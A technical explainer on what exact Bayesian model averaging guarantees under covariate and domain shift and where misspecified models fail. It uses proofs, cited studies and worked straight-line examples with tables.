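# Exact Bayesian model averaging under misspecification and domain shift

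## What does exact Bayesian model averaging promise, and on what conditions?

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) averages the predictions of every model under consideration, weighting each model by its probability given the data, rather than relying on the one model that fits best. Statisticians developed the method on small models. Machine-learning researchers now apply approximate versions of it to neural networks, where a "model" means one setting of the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters. Much of BMA's appeal is that its predictions become less certain where the models disagree, whereas a single trained network often gives confident answers on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

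Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), three researchers at DeepMind, raised an early doubt about whether BMA is safe to use when the inputs change after training. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, they wrote that BMA, even when exact, "is not guaranteed be robust to mis-specification with respect to domain shift" (the missing "to" is theirs). They used "mis-specification" to mean that none of the models is right, and "domain shift" to mean that the test data come from a different source than the training data. The remark ends a paragraph in their introduction on why other ways of combining networks might outperform Bayesian averaging. They gave no argument for it and did not test it, since their experiments compared their own method with approximate rather than exact Bayesian methods.

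Taken literally, the remark is hard to dispute, since few methods carry guarantees once their assumptions fail. It is informative only alongside a statement of what exact BMA does guarantee. Those guarantees are substantial, and some hold under certain kinds of shift.

### From prior to prediction

Suppose the data $D$ are pairs of an input $x$ and an outcome $y$. A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to each input a probability distribution over outcomes, $p(y\mid x,\theta)$. For a straight line with noise, $\theta$ is the intercept and the slope, and the distribution is a bell curve centred on the line. Read as a function of $\theta$, with the observed data filled in, this expression is the likelihood. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the probability that the forecaster gives to each setting before seeing data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales, which yields the posterior:

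$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The BMA forecast at a new input $x^*$ is the posterior predictive, the average of all the models' predictions under the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

If there are only a handful of models, a sum replaces the integral and nothing else changes.

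Exact BMA means this average over the true posterior. The average has a closed form for a line with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, but not for a neural network. For a network, the nearest substitute is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method for sampling parameter settings. It moves through parameter space like a frictionless ball rolling over a landscape that is lower where the posterior density is higher, with occasional random kicks. If HMC runs for long enough, the settings it visits follow the true posterior. BMA with long, high-accuracy sampling of this kind is near-exact, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) needed several hours on eight processors for networks that were small even then.

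Most practitioners therefore skip the integral. They usually use the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single setting of the parameters with the highest posterior density. Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, roughly finds this solution, because the logarithm of a Gaussian prior is such a penalty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble, which trains several networks (five by default) separately from different random starts and averages their predictions equally. It resembles BMA in form, but the weights in the average are not posterior probabilities.

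Another variant, the tempered posterior, raises the posterior, or only its likelihood, to the power $1/T$. A temperature $T$ below one sharpens the distribution, producing a "cold posterior". Izmailov and colleagues used $T=0.01$ for their cold posterior, which concentrates the distribution much more around the single best parameter setting than Bayes' rule does. The guarantee discussed below applies to $T=1$.

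### Terms for error and for shift

The log score of a forecast $q$ is $\log q(y)$, the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher is better, and a forecaster who gave a tiny probability to what happened pays heavily. If outcomes really follow a distribution $p$, the expected loss in log score from forecasting $q$ instead of $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

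$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Calibration is a weaker requirement. It means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70 percent of the events forecast at 70 percent should happen. A forecaster who always states the long-run average rate of rain is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

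A BMA forecast includes two kinds of uncertainty. The first is the noise within each model, which more data will not remove. The second is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right, which BMA measures by how much the plausible models disagree at a given input. As data accumulate, the posterior usually narrows around fewer and fewer settings, a process called posterior contraction, and the disagreement shrinks. Contraction can fail in some directions while it succeeds in others. For example, if every training input for a straight line is at $x=0.5$, more data will determine the line's height at that point more precisely, but its slope will be about as uncertain after a million observations as after ten.

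A model class is misspecified when no setting of its parameters produces the true relation between input and outcome. Some authors also use the term prior misspecification for cases where the class contains the truth but the prior is unsuitable. The two need separate treatment because they fail differently. In *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, Clarke and Yao (2023) sort prediction problems by how close the forecaster's list of models comes to the truth. In M-closed problems, one model on the list is true. In M-complete problems, a best predictor exists, but nobody can write it down or gather enough data to approximate it well. In M-open problems, there may be no stable source of data. Clarke and Yao think most people who collect data believe they face M-complete problems, which is a reason for caution in applying theorems proved for M-closed ones.

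When the model class is wrong, the posterior usually still concentrates, but not on the truth. *Better together* (2017), a paper on models built from linked modules, states the standard result that, under weak conditions, the posterior concentrates around the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. This value is called the pseudo-true parameter. For a model of outcomes given inputs, the divergence is averaged over the training inputs.

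Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes between training and test, while the outcome's dependence on the input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Domain shift is a looser term for test data from a different but related source. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues extend the term to test sets whose classes never occurred in training, where the network cannot give a correct answer and the best possible result is high uncertainty.

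### The guarantee and its proof

Assume that the true $\theta$ really is a random draw from the forecaster's prior and that the outcomes really arise from the likelihood. Fix a dataset $D$ and a new input $x^*$. By the ordinary rules of probability, the distribution of the next outcome given everything the forecaster has seen is the posterior predictive; write $m(y)$ for it. Any rival forecast $q$ then has expected log score $\int m(y)\log q(y)\,dy$, and its shortfall against BMA is

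$$\int m(y)\log m(y)\,dy-\int m(y)\log q(y)\,dy=\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,q)\ \ge\ 0$$

The proof used an arbitrary dataset and input and did not depend on where the input came from, so the result holds for every dataset and every input. No other method using the same data has a better expected log score, whether it is a single best fit, an equal-weight ensemble or an algorithm not yet invented.

The appendix on related work in *Variational Prediction* (2023) credits the result to a paper that the statistician John Aitchison published in 1975. Aitchison contrasted "estimative" forecasts, which plug in one estimate of the parameters, with "predictive" ones, which average over them, and showed that the posterior predictive has the smallest average KL divergence from the truth. Clarke and Yao, following him, split that average into two parts. With $p_\theta$ for the forecast of the single model $\theta$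 at $x^*$, the divergence that the forecaster should expect from using $q$ is

$$\int \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta=\int \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,m)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta+\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$. It is the average divergence of the plausible models from their mixture, which is the epistemic uncertainty at $x^*$. The forecaster cannot reduce it without more data. The second term is avoidable, and BMA sets it to zero.

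Calibration follows under the same assumption. If we repeated the whole process many times, each time with a fresh $\theta$ from the prior, fresh data and a fresh outcome, events that BMA gave a probability of 70 percent would happen 70 percent of the time, because each had a 70 percent chance given the data. The same argument covers credible intervals, which are ranges that hold a stated share of the posterior. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues, 2004), a note by particle physicists on setting upper limits, proves that 90 percent credible intervals contain the true parameter 90 percent of the time, averaged over parameters drawn from the prior.

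### Why a change of inputs alone leaves the guarantee standing

One might expect a hidden assumption that test inputs resemble training inputs, since nearly all of machine learning makes it. The posterior needs no such assumption. Suppose the forecaster also models the inputs, with parameters $\phi$ for their distribution, and holds $\phi$ and $\theta$ independent before seeing data. The joint posterior then comes apart into two factors:

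$$p(\theta,\phi\mid D)\ \propto\ \Big[p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\Big]\,\Big[p(\phi)\prod_i p(x_i\mid\phi)\Big]$$

The left-hand factor is the posterior for $\theta$ from before, up to scale. The right-hand factor contains whatever the forecaster assumes about the inputs and anything that unlabelled test inputs could reveal. The positions of the training inputs affect which features of $\theta$ the data constrain, but the formula does not use the distribution they came from. If $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ does not, every step of the proof still holds, so covariate shift alone does not break the guarantee.

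*On the Use of Sparse Filtering for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2016) describes purely conditional models, such as Gaussian processes (a Bayesian method that puts a prior directly on functions), as immune to covariate shift. It contrasts them with standard algorithms, which minimise an average error over the training inputs and so depend on where those inputs lie. The immunity holds if the model class contains the true distribution of outputs given inputs. Otherwise, the posterior approaches a pseudo-true parameter defined by an average over the training inputs, so the result again depends on where those inputs lie.

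Others see a defect in the same algebra. *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (2021) points out that in the standard model a forecaster gains nothing from looking at unlabelled test inputs first, because $\theta$ and $\phi$ are assumed independent. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, criticize this more strongly. They write that a new test input does not affect the predictive uncertainty because it does not alter the posterior, and they propose a prior that depends on the test inputs.

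The posterior over $\theta$ is the same for every test input $x^*$, but the forecast depends on $x^*$ through $p(y\mid x^*,\theta)$. Two lines that nearly coincide over the training inputs can be far apart elsewhere, so epistemic uncertainty in BMA can grow with distance from the data. Whether it grows by the right amount depends on the models and the prior. By the proof above, it does when the model is correct and the prior matches the truth.

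This guarantee depends on the independence assumption, however. It covers every test input $x^*$, provided that $x^*$ is fixed or chosen by someone who knows no more about $\theta$ than the data reveal. If the choice of $x^*$ carries further information about $\theta$, the posterior given the data alone is no longer the right one to average over. This would happen, for example, if an opponent who knew the true $\theta$ searched for the input where the forecast is worst.

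### An average over the prior

The most important qualification is that "expected" means averaged over truths drawn from the prior. BMA has the best score and the right coverage on that average, but not necessarily for the one truth the forecaster faces.

A credible interval's coverage at a particular parameter value can differ greatly from its coverage averaged over the prior. Suppose an unknown number $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecaster observes it once with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The posterior is centred halfway between zero and the observation, and the 95 percent credible interval extends 1.39 to either side of that centre. Over repeated draws of that observation, the interval contains the truth 99 percent of the time if $\theta=0$, 78 percent if $\theta=2$, 41 percent if $\theta=3$, and practically never if $\theta=10$.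 Coverage averaged over the prior is still exactly 95 percent, because the prior gives values as extreme as 10 almost no probability.

Heinrich and colleagues also warn that in some physics problems, a 95 percent credible interval can have zero coverage for some values of the parameter. They prove that this does not happen in their simple opening example, a count of rare events with no background and an exactly known detection rate, where the 90 percent upper limit always has at least 90 percent coverage. Still, they call the averaging theorem of academic rather than practical interest, especially with a flat prior, because very large event rates then dominate the average, while physicists mostly care about small ones. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also distinguishes coverage averaged over the prior from coverage at each parameter value, and adds that credible intervals typically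 have guarantees for the latter only in the limit of large data.

So the guarantee needs a prior that matches the distribution that the true parameters come from. *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) restricts its calibration result to that case. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) considers a sequence of studies whose true parameters come from some distribution. It proves correct coverage over the sequence when the investigator's prior matches that distribution, but calls it fanciful to suppose that the investigator would know the distribution exactly. This is even harder to suppose for a neural network, because few people could say what a Gaussian distribution over a million weights implies about digits or house numbers, let alone whether the true relation looks like a typical draw from it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also listed a "correct" prior among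 the things a Bayesian network's uncertainty depends on, shortly before their remark on exact BMA.

If the likelihood is correct, there are two ways to depend less on the prior. The first is to collect more data. In regular models with few parameters, the likelihood eventually outweighs any prior that does not rule out the truth, and coverage approaches the stated level at each parameter value, but only for the features of $\theta$ that the data test. The second is to optimize performance at the worst $\theta$ instead of average performance. This problem is generally hard, but when the model has enough symmetry, the solution is again a posterior predictive, with a prior determined by the symmetry. *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors* (Bolik and Hofmann, 2024) proves this for forecasting the next draw from a multivariate normal distribution and for Gaussian-process regression with a fixed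 length scale. The theorem still assumes a correct likelihood, and general neural networks lack the symmetry it requires.

The guarantee also requires the outcome's dependence on the input, $p(y\mid x)$, to stay the same after the shift. Many real domain shifts change it, for example when a hospital starts coding its diagnoses differently or a sensor drifts. BMA cannot account for such a change unless the forecaster built it into the model.

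BMA does not guarantee that the uncertainty will be small. If the data don't constrain some direction of $\theta$ and the prediction at the new input depends on it, the right forecast is wide, and even the best available score may be poor. In the case where every training input is at $x=0.5$, suppose the intercept and slope have independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1. The posterior standard deviation of the line's height at $x=3$ then never falls below 2.2, however many observations arrive. That figure is exactly right on average over the prior, but the forecast is useless to anyone who needs the height to within 0.1.

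### How much accuracy a shift costs when the model is correct

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise form for the excess loss in log score on a target distribution in a well-behaved case. The parametric model is correct, and maximum likelihood fits it to $n$ labelled examples from a source distribution. Maximum likelihood picks the single $\theta$ under which the data were most probable, which is the MAP solution without the prior.

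The answer depends on the Fisher information, a matrix that records how sharply an average observation pins down each direction of $\theta$. Write $I_S$ for the matrix computed over source inputs and $I_T$ for the one over target inputs. Once $n$ passes a threshold, Ge and colleagues prove that with high probability the excess loss is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})}{n}$$

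up to a logarithmic factor, where Tr denotes the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The inverse $I_S^{-1}$, divided by $n$, describes how far the estimate strays in each direction, and $I_T$ describes how much a stray in that direction costs on the target. With no shift the two matrices cancel and the trace equals $d$, the number of parameters.

They also prove a lower bound of the same order on the worst-case error of any other estimator of $\theta$ that uses the same source data, where the worst case is taken over a neighbourhood of possible true values of $\theta$. Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal, meaning that no other estimator improves on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The bound covers estimators that reweight the training data towards the target inputs, which is worthwhile only when the model is wrong. The result holds even when source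 and target inputs overlap little, whereas most earlier theory assumed substantial overlap.

In one example, the source inputs follow a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. The target distribution has its mean shifted by a vector $\alpha$ and its standard deviation in each dimension multiplied by $\sigma$, so the trace is $\|\alpha\|^2+\sigma^2 d$. In ten dimensions with $\sigma=1$, shifting the mean by a distance of 10 raises the trace from 10 to 110, so the same accuracy takes eleven times as much data.

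These results concern a single estimate rather than an average, but for a correct model with plenty of data the difference is slight, because the posterior contracts around the maximum-likelihood estimate. A straight line shows both how slight it is and what an honest forecast far from the data looks like. Let the truth be a line plus Gaussian noise, with training inputs uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. In units of the noise variance the source information matrix and its inverse are

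$$I_S=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix},\qquad I_S^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-6\\-6&12\end{pmatrix}$$

For a prediction at a single point $x$ the trace works out as $4-12x+12x^2$, which is the same as $1+12(x-\tfrac12)^2$. Averaged over the training interval it is 2, one for each parameter. At $x=3$ it is 76. The same accuracy there takes 38 times as much data as it does within the training range. (A single target point meets the conditions of only the upper bound, because one point cannot test both parameters. Target inputs spread evenly between 2.9 and 3.1 meet those of both, and the trace for them is 76.04.)

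With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the standard deviation of the fitted line's height is 0.1 times the square root of the trace over $n$:

| Input $x$ | Trace | Standard deviation of the line, $n=1000$ | $n$ needed for a standard deviation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.003 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.006 | 400 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.017 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 76 | 0.028 | 7,600 |
| 10 | 1,084 | 0.104 | 108,400 |

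A Bayesian with a flat prior on intercept and slope reports exactly these standard deviations as the epistemic uncertainty in the forecast, and they are calibrated. At $x=3$ with $n=1000$, the 95 percent interval for the line's height is the estimate plus or minus 0.054, and over repeated datasets it contains the true height 95 percent of the time. In this model, that coverage holds for every true line, whereas the general guarantee is only for the average over a prior. But if the slope were 1.0 in training and 1.1 in the target domain, the forecast at $x=3$ would be off by about 0.3, nearly eleven times its epistemic standard deviation.

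We can also compute the gain from averaging here. Let $h$ be the trace divided by $n$. At a given input, the plug-in forecast, which treats the fitted line as certain, has an expected KL divergence from the truth of $h/2$, while the posterior predictive has $\tfrac12\ln(1+h)$. For a prediction at $x=3$, these are about 1.9 and 0.8 with 20 training points, and about 0.038 and 0.037 with 1,000. Averaging helps most when data are few and the input is far from the training inputs, which is where people want it to help. If the model is correct, averaging doesn't increase the expected divergence at any input.

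It is debatable how much of this carries over to neural networks. Ge and colleagues suggest that it increasingly does, since large models can express so many functions that the well-specified case approximately holds. But the parameters of a larger class are also harder to identify from data. Ge and colleagues' bounds need $I_S$ to be invertible, so the training data must carry at least a little information about every direction of $\theta$. This condition fails in a network with redundant weights or inputs that never vary. They list removing such regularity assumptions as future work, and note that other researchers have already shown plain maximum likelihood to be suboptimal under covariate shift in a nonparametric setting, where the class is too rich to describe with a fixed list of parameters.

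That argument also depends partly on the word "approximately." A thousand points between 0 and 1 can show that a relation is very nearly straight over that interval, but not that it stays straight as far as 3. The same line fitted to a gentle curve would have almost the same standard deviation of 0.028.

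## What happens under shift when no setting of the model is right?

Suppose the true relation is a gentle curve and every model in the class is a straight line. With enough data, the posterior still narrows around the line that predicts best at the training inputs, but that line may predict poorly at other inputs.

### Where the posterior settles

Write $p_0(y\mid x)$ for the true distribution of outcomes, which no setting of the parameters reproduces, and $p_S(x)$ for the density of the training inputs. For any two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$, Bayes' rule gives

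$$\log\frac{p(\theta\mid D)}{p(\theta'\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta')}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta')}$$

The prior's share is fixed, while the sum gains a term with every observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches $K_S(\theta')-K_S(\theta)$, where

$$K_S(\theta)=\int \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,\theta)\big)\,p_S(x)\,dx$$

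The posterior odds of $\theta$ over $\theta'$ therefore grow roughly like $e^{n[K_S(\theta')-K_S(\theta)]}$. A setting that is only slightly closer to the truth on this measure ends up with nearly all the weight, even if both settings are far from the truth. The setting that minimises $K_S$ is the pseudo-true parameter, $\theta^\dagger$.

The problem under shift comes from the factor $p_S(x)$, which weights the error at each input by how common that input is in training and ignores errors at inputs that never occur there. The weighting makes no difference for a correct model, because one setting has zero divergence at every input and so minimises the average under any weighting, as Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3*. When the model is wrong, every setting has errors at some inputs, and $p_S$ determines where the best-fitting setting has them. *Improving predictive inference under covariate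 shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that ordinary maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal for the target population too if the model is correct, but generally not if it is wrong. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) turns this contrast into a definition, calling a fitted quantity well specified if it stays the same for every acceptable distribution of the inputs.

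The argument above compares only two settings. For a whole parameter space, the classic paper *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain more than one point. If it does, the posterior need not converge. A fair coin provides an example when the class contains just two models, one with a 25 percent chance of heads and the other with 75 percent. Both have the same divergence from the truth, and with equal priors the log odds between them are the number of heads minus the number of tails, times $\log 3$. After 10,000 flips a gap of 100 between heads and tails is typical, which gives odds of more than $10^{47}$ to one in favour of one of the two wrong models. With more flips, the odds eventually favour the other model, and later the first one again.

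### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The model is a straight line with Gaussian noise whose size the forecaster also learns, and the data have 1,000 inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1. For this model, the least-squares line minimises $K_S$ when the noise variance equals the average squared distance from the line.

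The covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ on the unit interval is $\tfrac14-\tfrac16=\tfrac1{12}$. The variance of $x$ is also $\tfrac1{12}$, so the best slope is 1. The line has to pass through the two means, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac13$, which makes it

$$y=x-\tfrac16$$

Its distance from the curve is $x^2-x+\tfrac16$, whose average square over the training inputs is $\tfrac1{180}$, or about 0.0056. Adding the true noise variance of 0.01 gives a learned variance of 0.0156 and a standard deviation of 0.125. The misfit thus enters the posterior as a little extra noise. This is tolerable inside the training range, but not exact. At $x=1$, the 95 percent predictive interval contains about 78 percent of outcomes.

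At $x=3$ the line's height is 2.83 and the true value is 9. With the larger noise variance, the formula for the correct straight line gives a posterior standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0156\times 76/1000}$, or 0.034, for the line's height. Including the noise, the predictive standard deviation is 0.129, so the forecast misses by about 48 predictive standard deviations.

| Input $x$ | True height | Best line | Posterior sd of the line | Full predictive sd | Error in predictive sds |
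|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.125 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.014 | 0.126 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.83 | 0.021 | 0.126 | 17 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 2.83 | 0.034 | 0.129 | 48 |

With a correct model, the standard deviation of the line at $x=3$ was 0.028, and the typical error was about that size. Here the standard deviation is nearly the same, but the error is about 6.2. A million observations would reduce the standard deviation of the line to 0.001 but leave the error at about 6.2.

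The class contains a line that predicts well at the new inputs. For inputs between 2.9 and 3.1, the best line is very nearly $y=6x-9$, which stays within 0.01 of the curve. The posterior gives this line practically no weight because it is very far from the curve between 0 and 1. Even with the noise level most favourable to it, each training observation multiplies the odds against it by a geometric average of about 52, so ten observations put them at more than $10^{17}$ to one. Averaging over the posterior doesn't help, because after a thousand observations the lines with any appreciable weight all pass within about 0.1 of each other at $x=3$.

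Misfit of this kind can also be mistaken for a real difference between groups. In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Richard Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) imagine a study of income and education in which men and women follow the same curve but have different amounts of schooling. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group finds two different slopes and may conclude that education affects income differently for men and women. With $y=x^2$, for example, the fitted slope is 1 when inputs are spread over 0 to 1, and 3 when they are spread over 1 to 2. The relation is the same in both cases and only the inputs differ, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense.

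### Why the width is wrong as well

The posterior of a wrong model has another fault, which is present even when training and test inputs match. To see it, it helps to start with a correct, smooth model with a fixed number of parameters. As the dataset grows, the posterior of such a model approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, with the same spread as $\hat\theta$ has over repeated datasets (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). Credible intervals from large samples therefore have close to their stated coverage at each parameter value.

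Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved the version for wrong models. The posterior is still approximately normal and still centred on $\hat\theta$, which now estimates $\theta^\dagger$. But two covariance matrices that used to coincide have come apart:

$$\text{posterior: }\ \frac{1}{n}V^{-1}\qquad\qquad \text{sampling distribution of }\hat\theta\text{: }\ \frac{1}{n}V^{-1}MV^{-1}$$

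Here $V$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $K_S$ at $\theta^\dagger$, which measures how sharply the average fit worsens as $\theta$ moves away. $M$ is the covariance matrix of a single observation's log-likelihood gradient at $\theta^\dagger$, which measures how much that gradient varies between observations. If the model is correct, $V$ and $M$ both equal the Fisher information, and the expression on the right reduces to $V^{-1}/n$. Otherwise $M$ stays between the two copies of $V^{-1}$, and the result is called the sandwich covariance. The posterior's spread depends only on the curvature $V$, so it does not account for observations that scatter more or less than the model implies.

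Kleijn and van der Vaart give a one-parameter example in which the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance fixed at 1, but the data have variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior concentrates at the correct mean, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$, while that of the sample mean is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $\sigma=2$, a nominal 95 percent credible interval contains the true mean 67 percent of the time. With $\sigma=10$ it does so about 16 percent of the time, and with $\sigma=\tfrac12$ nearly always. More data don't help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) concludes more generally that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the nominal level even when the wrong model identifies the quantity of interest correctly.

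In real regressions, the usual standard errors, which a Bayesian with a flat prior would report as posterior standard deviations, can be smaller or larger than sandwich standard errors. In *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014), Buja, Berk and colleagues compared the two after regressing a measure of homelessness on features of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the share of industrial buildings, the usual standard error was 0.321 and the sandwich one 0.592. For median income, the usual one was larger, at 0.187 against 0.108. If the sandwich figures are right, a nominal 95 percent interval covers its target about 71 percent of the time for industrial buildings and more than 99 percent for income. Buja and colleagues also point out that when the true relationship is curved, a fitted line varies between datasets even with no noise in the outcomes, because the inputs differ slightly from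 one dataset to the next.

The line fitted to $y=x^2$ also has this fault, but mildly. The sandwich formula gives a standard deviation of 0.038 for the fitted height at $x=3$, while the posterior gives 0.034. A 95 percent credible interval there covers the height of the *best line* about 93 percent of the time, but it almost never covers the height of the curve, which is 9. Correcting the posterior's width would only slightly widen the interval around 2.83, so it would still miss the curve.

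*Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (Müller, 2013) examines the loss a decision-maker incurs from the mismatch in width. Müller notes that inference about the pseudo-true parameter makes sense only if that parameter remains the object of interest. It might be in a survey, where the average slope over a population can be worth knowing even if the relation is curved. But a forecaster predicting at $x=3$ has no use for the line that fits best between 0 and 1.

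All these results need regularity conditions. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, removed the usual smoothness assumptions for both correct and incorrect models, provided that the log-likelihood is concave in the parameters and the prior is log-concave. Logistic regression meets the first requirement, but neural networks generally do not, and a network's posterior may have many separated peaks instead of one. For networks, the theorem therefore shows what can go wrong but doesn't give a formula for how large the error will be.

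### What a posterior under a wrong model is still optimal for

If the model is wrong, the posterior can't be the probability that each setting is true, since the forecaster knows that none of them is. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews another reading, which he takes from Bissiri and colleagues. Among all probability distributions $q$ over the parameters, the posterior is the one that minimises

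$$\int q(\theta)\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\Big]d\theta+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

The first term is the log loss on the data, averaged over $q$. The second penalizes moving away from the prior. The claim follows because the whole expression can be rearranged into $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{posterior})$ minus the logarithm of the constant in the denominator of Bayes' rule. That constant doesn't involve $q$, so the expression is smallest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $q$ is the posterior.

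None of this assumes that the model contains the truth. There are also independent reasons to use KL divergence and the log score. Measuring the distance from the prior by KL divergence makes the update coherent, so a forecaster who processes the data in two batches gets the same posterior as one who processes them together. A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution gets the best expected score, and the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened.

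When the model is wrong, the posterior is still a well-defined compromise between prior opinion and fit, and Jewson calls it valid provided one agrees that the criterion is a suitable measure of posterior beliefs. That proviso is hard to accept for a forecast under shift. The sum runs over the training points only, so $y=x-\tfrac16$ scores well for its performance between 0 and 1, whatever happens at 3. The criterion doesn't require coverage either, and Jewson reports that posterior intervals stop being confidence sets when the model is wrong. Even within the training data, the log loss grows without limit as the probability given to an outcome approaches zero, so a few outliers or a small change in the tails of the model can move $\theta^\dagger$ a long way. Some statisticians respond by changing the loss or its weight, which gives generalised posteriors.

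Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask whether someone who doubts a model should act on its pseudo-true parameter. They remove sampling error by assuming that the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data exactly. In one example, an analyst knows how often a yes-or-no outcome occurs at each of several inputs, fits a logistic curve to those frequencies, and wants the probabilities at two inputs that never occurred. If the curve could be wrong in any way at all, the known frequencies are compatible with any probabilities at those two inputs, and only beliefs about the size and form of the misfit can narrow the range.

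Andrews and colleagues then consider a class of priors over such misfits, for problems in which the parameters enter linearly. They find that the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only as the misfit becomes negligible under the prior, and that seemingly small changes to the prior prevent this concentration. A decision-maker with the required prior must also keep assuming that the misfit is as small as the data permit, even after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. An ordinary posterior over straight lines is an extreme case, since it rules out any misfit from the start.

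Luo, Stephens and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion from within Bayesian statistics in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification*. They consider the posterior for a parameter generally of little practical use, for prediction or anything else, if the parameter is defined only as the minimiser of some expected loss and has no meaning in the process that generated the data.

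### Are very large models close enough to right?

A defender of BMA can reply that people don't use linear models for images, and that large networks are close to well specified, as Ge and colleagues suggested. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) partly supports this reply. As a model class grows, it approximates the true function better, which brings the misspecified case closer to the well-specified one and makes predictions more robust to covariate shift.

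They also show that some of the problem remains in kernel ridge regression, which fits functions from a class that can be as small as the straight lines or have infinitely many dimensions. One such class approximates very wide neural networks. When the truth lies outside the class, the fitted function converges to the best approximation *for the training inputs*, just as the straight line does. Even a rich class can easily exclude the truth, for example if all its functions are smooth and the truth has a jump. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, had already shown that posteriors over infinite-dimensional models also concentrate near the points of smallest KL divergence. Jewson cautions that even very complex models may be misspecified, and according to *Models as Approximations II*, models are only ever well specified to a degree.

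How misspecified a model is depends on the inputs used to measure it. A good fit on held-out data from the training source shows that $K_S(\theta)$, the average divergence in the training domain, is small. If no input is more than $c$ times as common in the test domain as in training, the average divergence in the test domain is at most $c\,K_S(\theta)$, so a large, well-fitting model is safe in this respect when $c$ is moderate. But $c$ grows as the test inputs move into regions where training inputs were rare, and there is no bound if they move to where there were none. A correct model has zero divergence at every input, so its average divergence stays zero under any reweighting, but this isn't guaranteed for a model that is only approximately correct on the training inputs.

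The running example shows this if we replace the straight lines with quadratics and let the truth be $y=x^2$ up to $x=1$ and the tangent at that point, $y=2x-1$, beyond it. The model class contains the exact truth between 0 and 1, so no test on inputs from that interval could reveal a fault, whatever the sample size. With 1,000 observations, the posterior's forecast at $x=3$ is close to 9, with a full predictive standard deviation of 0.28. The true height is 5, 14 standard deviations away. The same data would have led to the same forecast if the curve had continued as a parabola, in which case the forecast would have been right.

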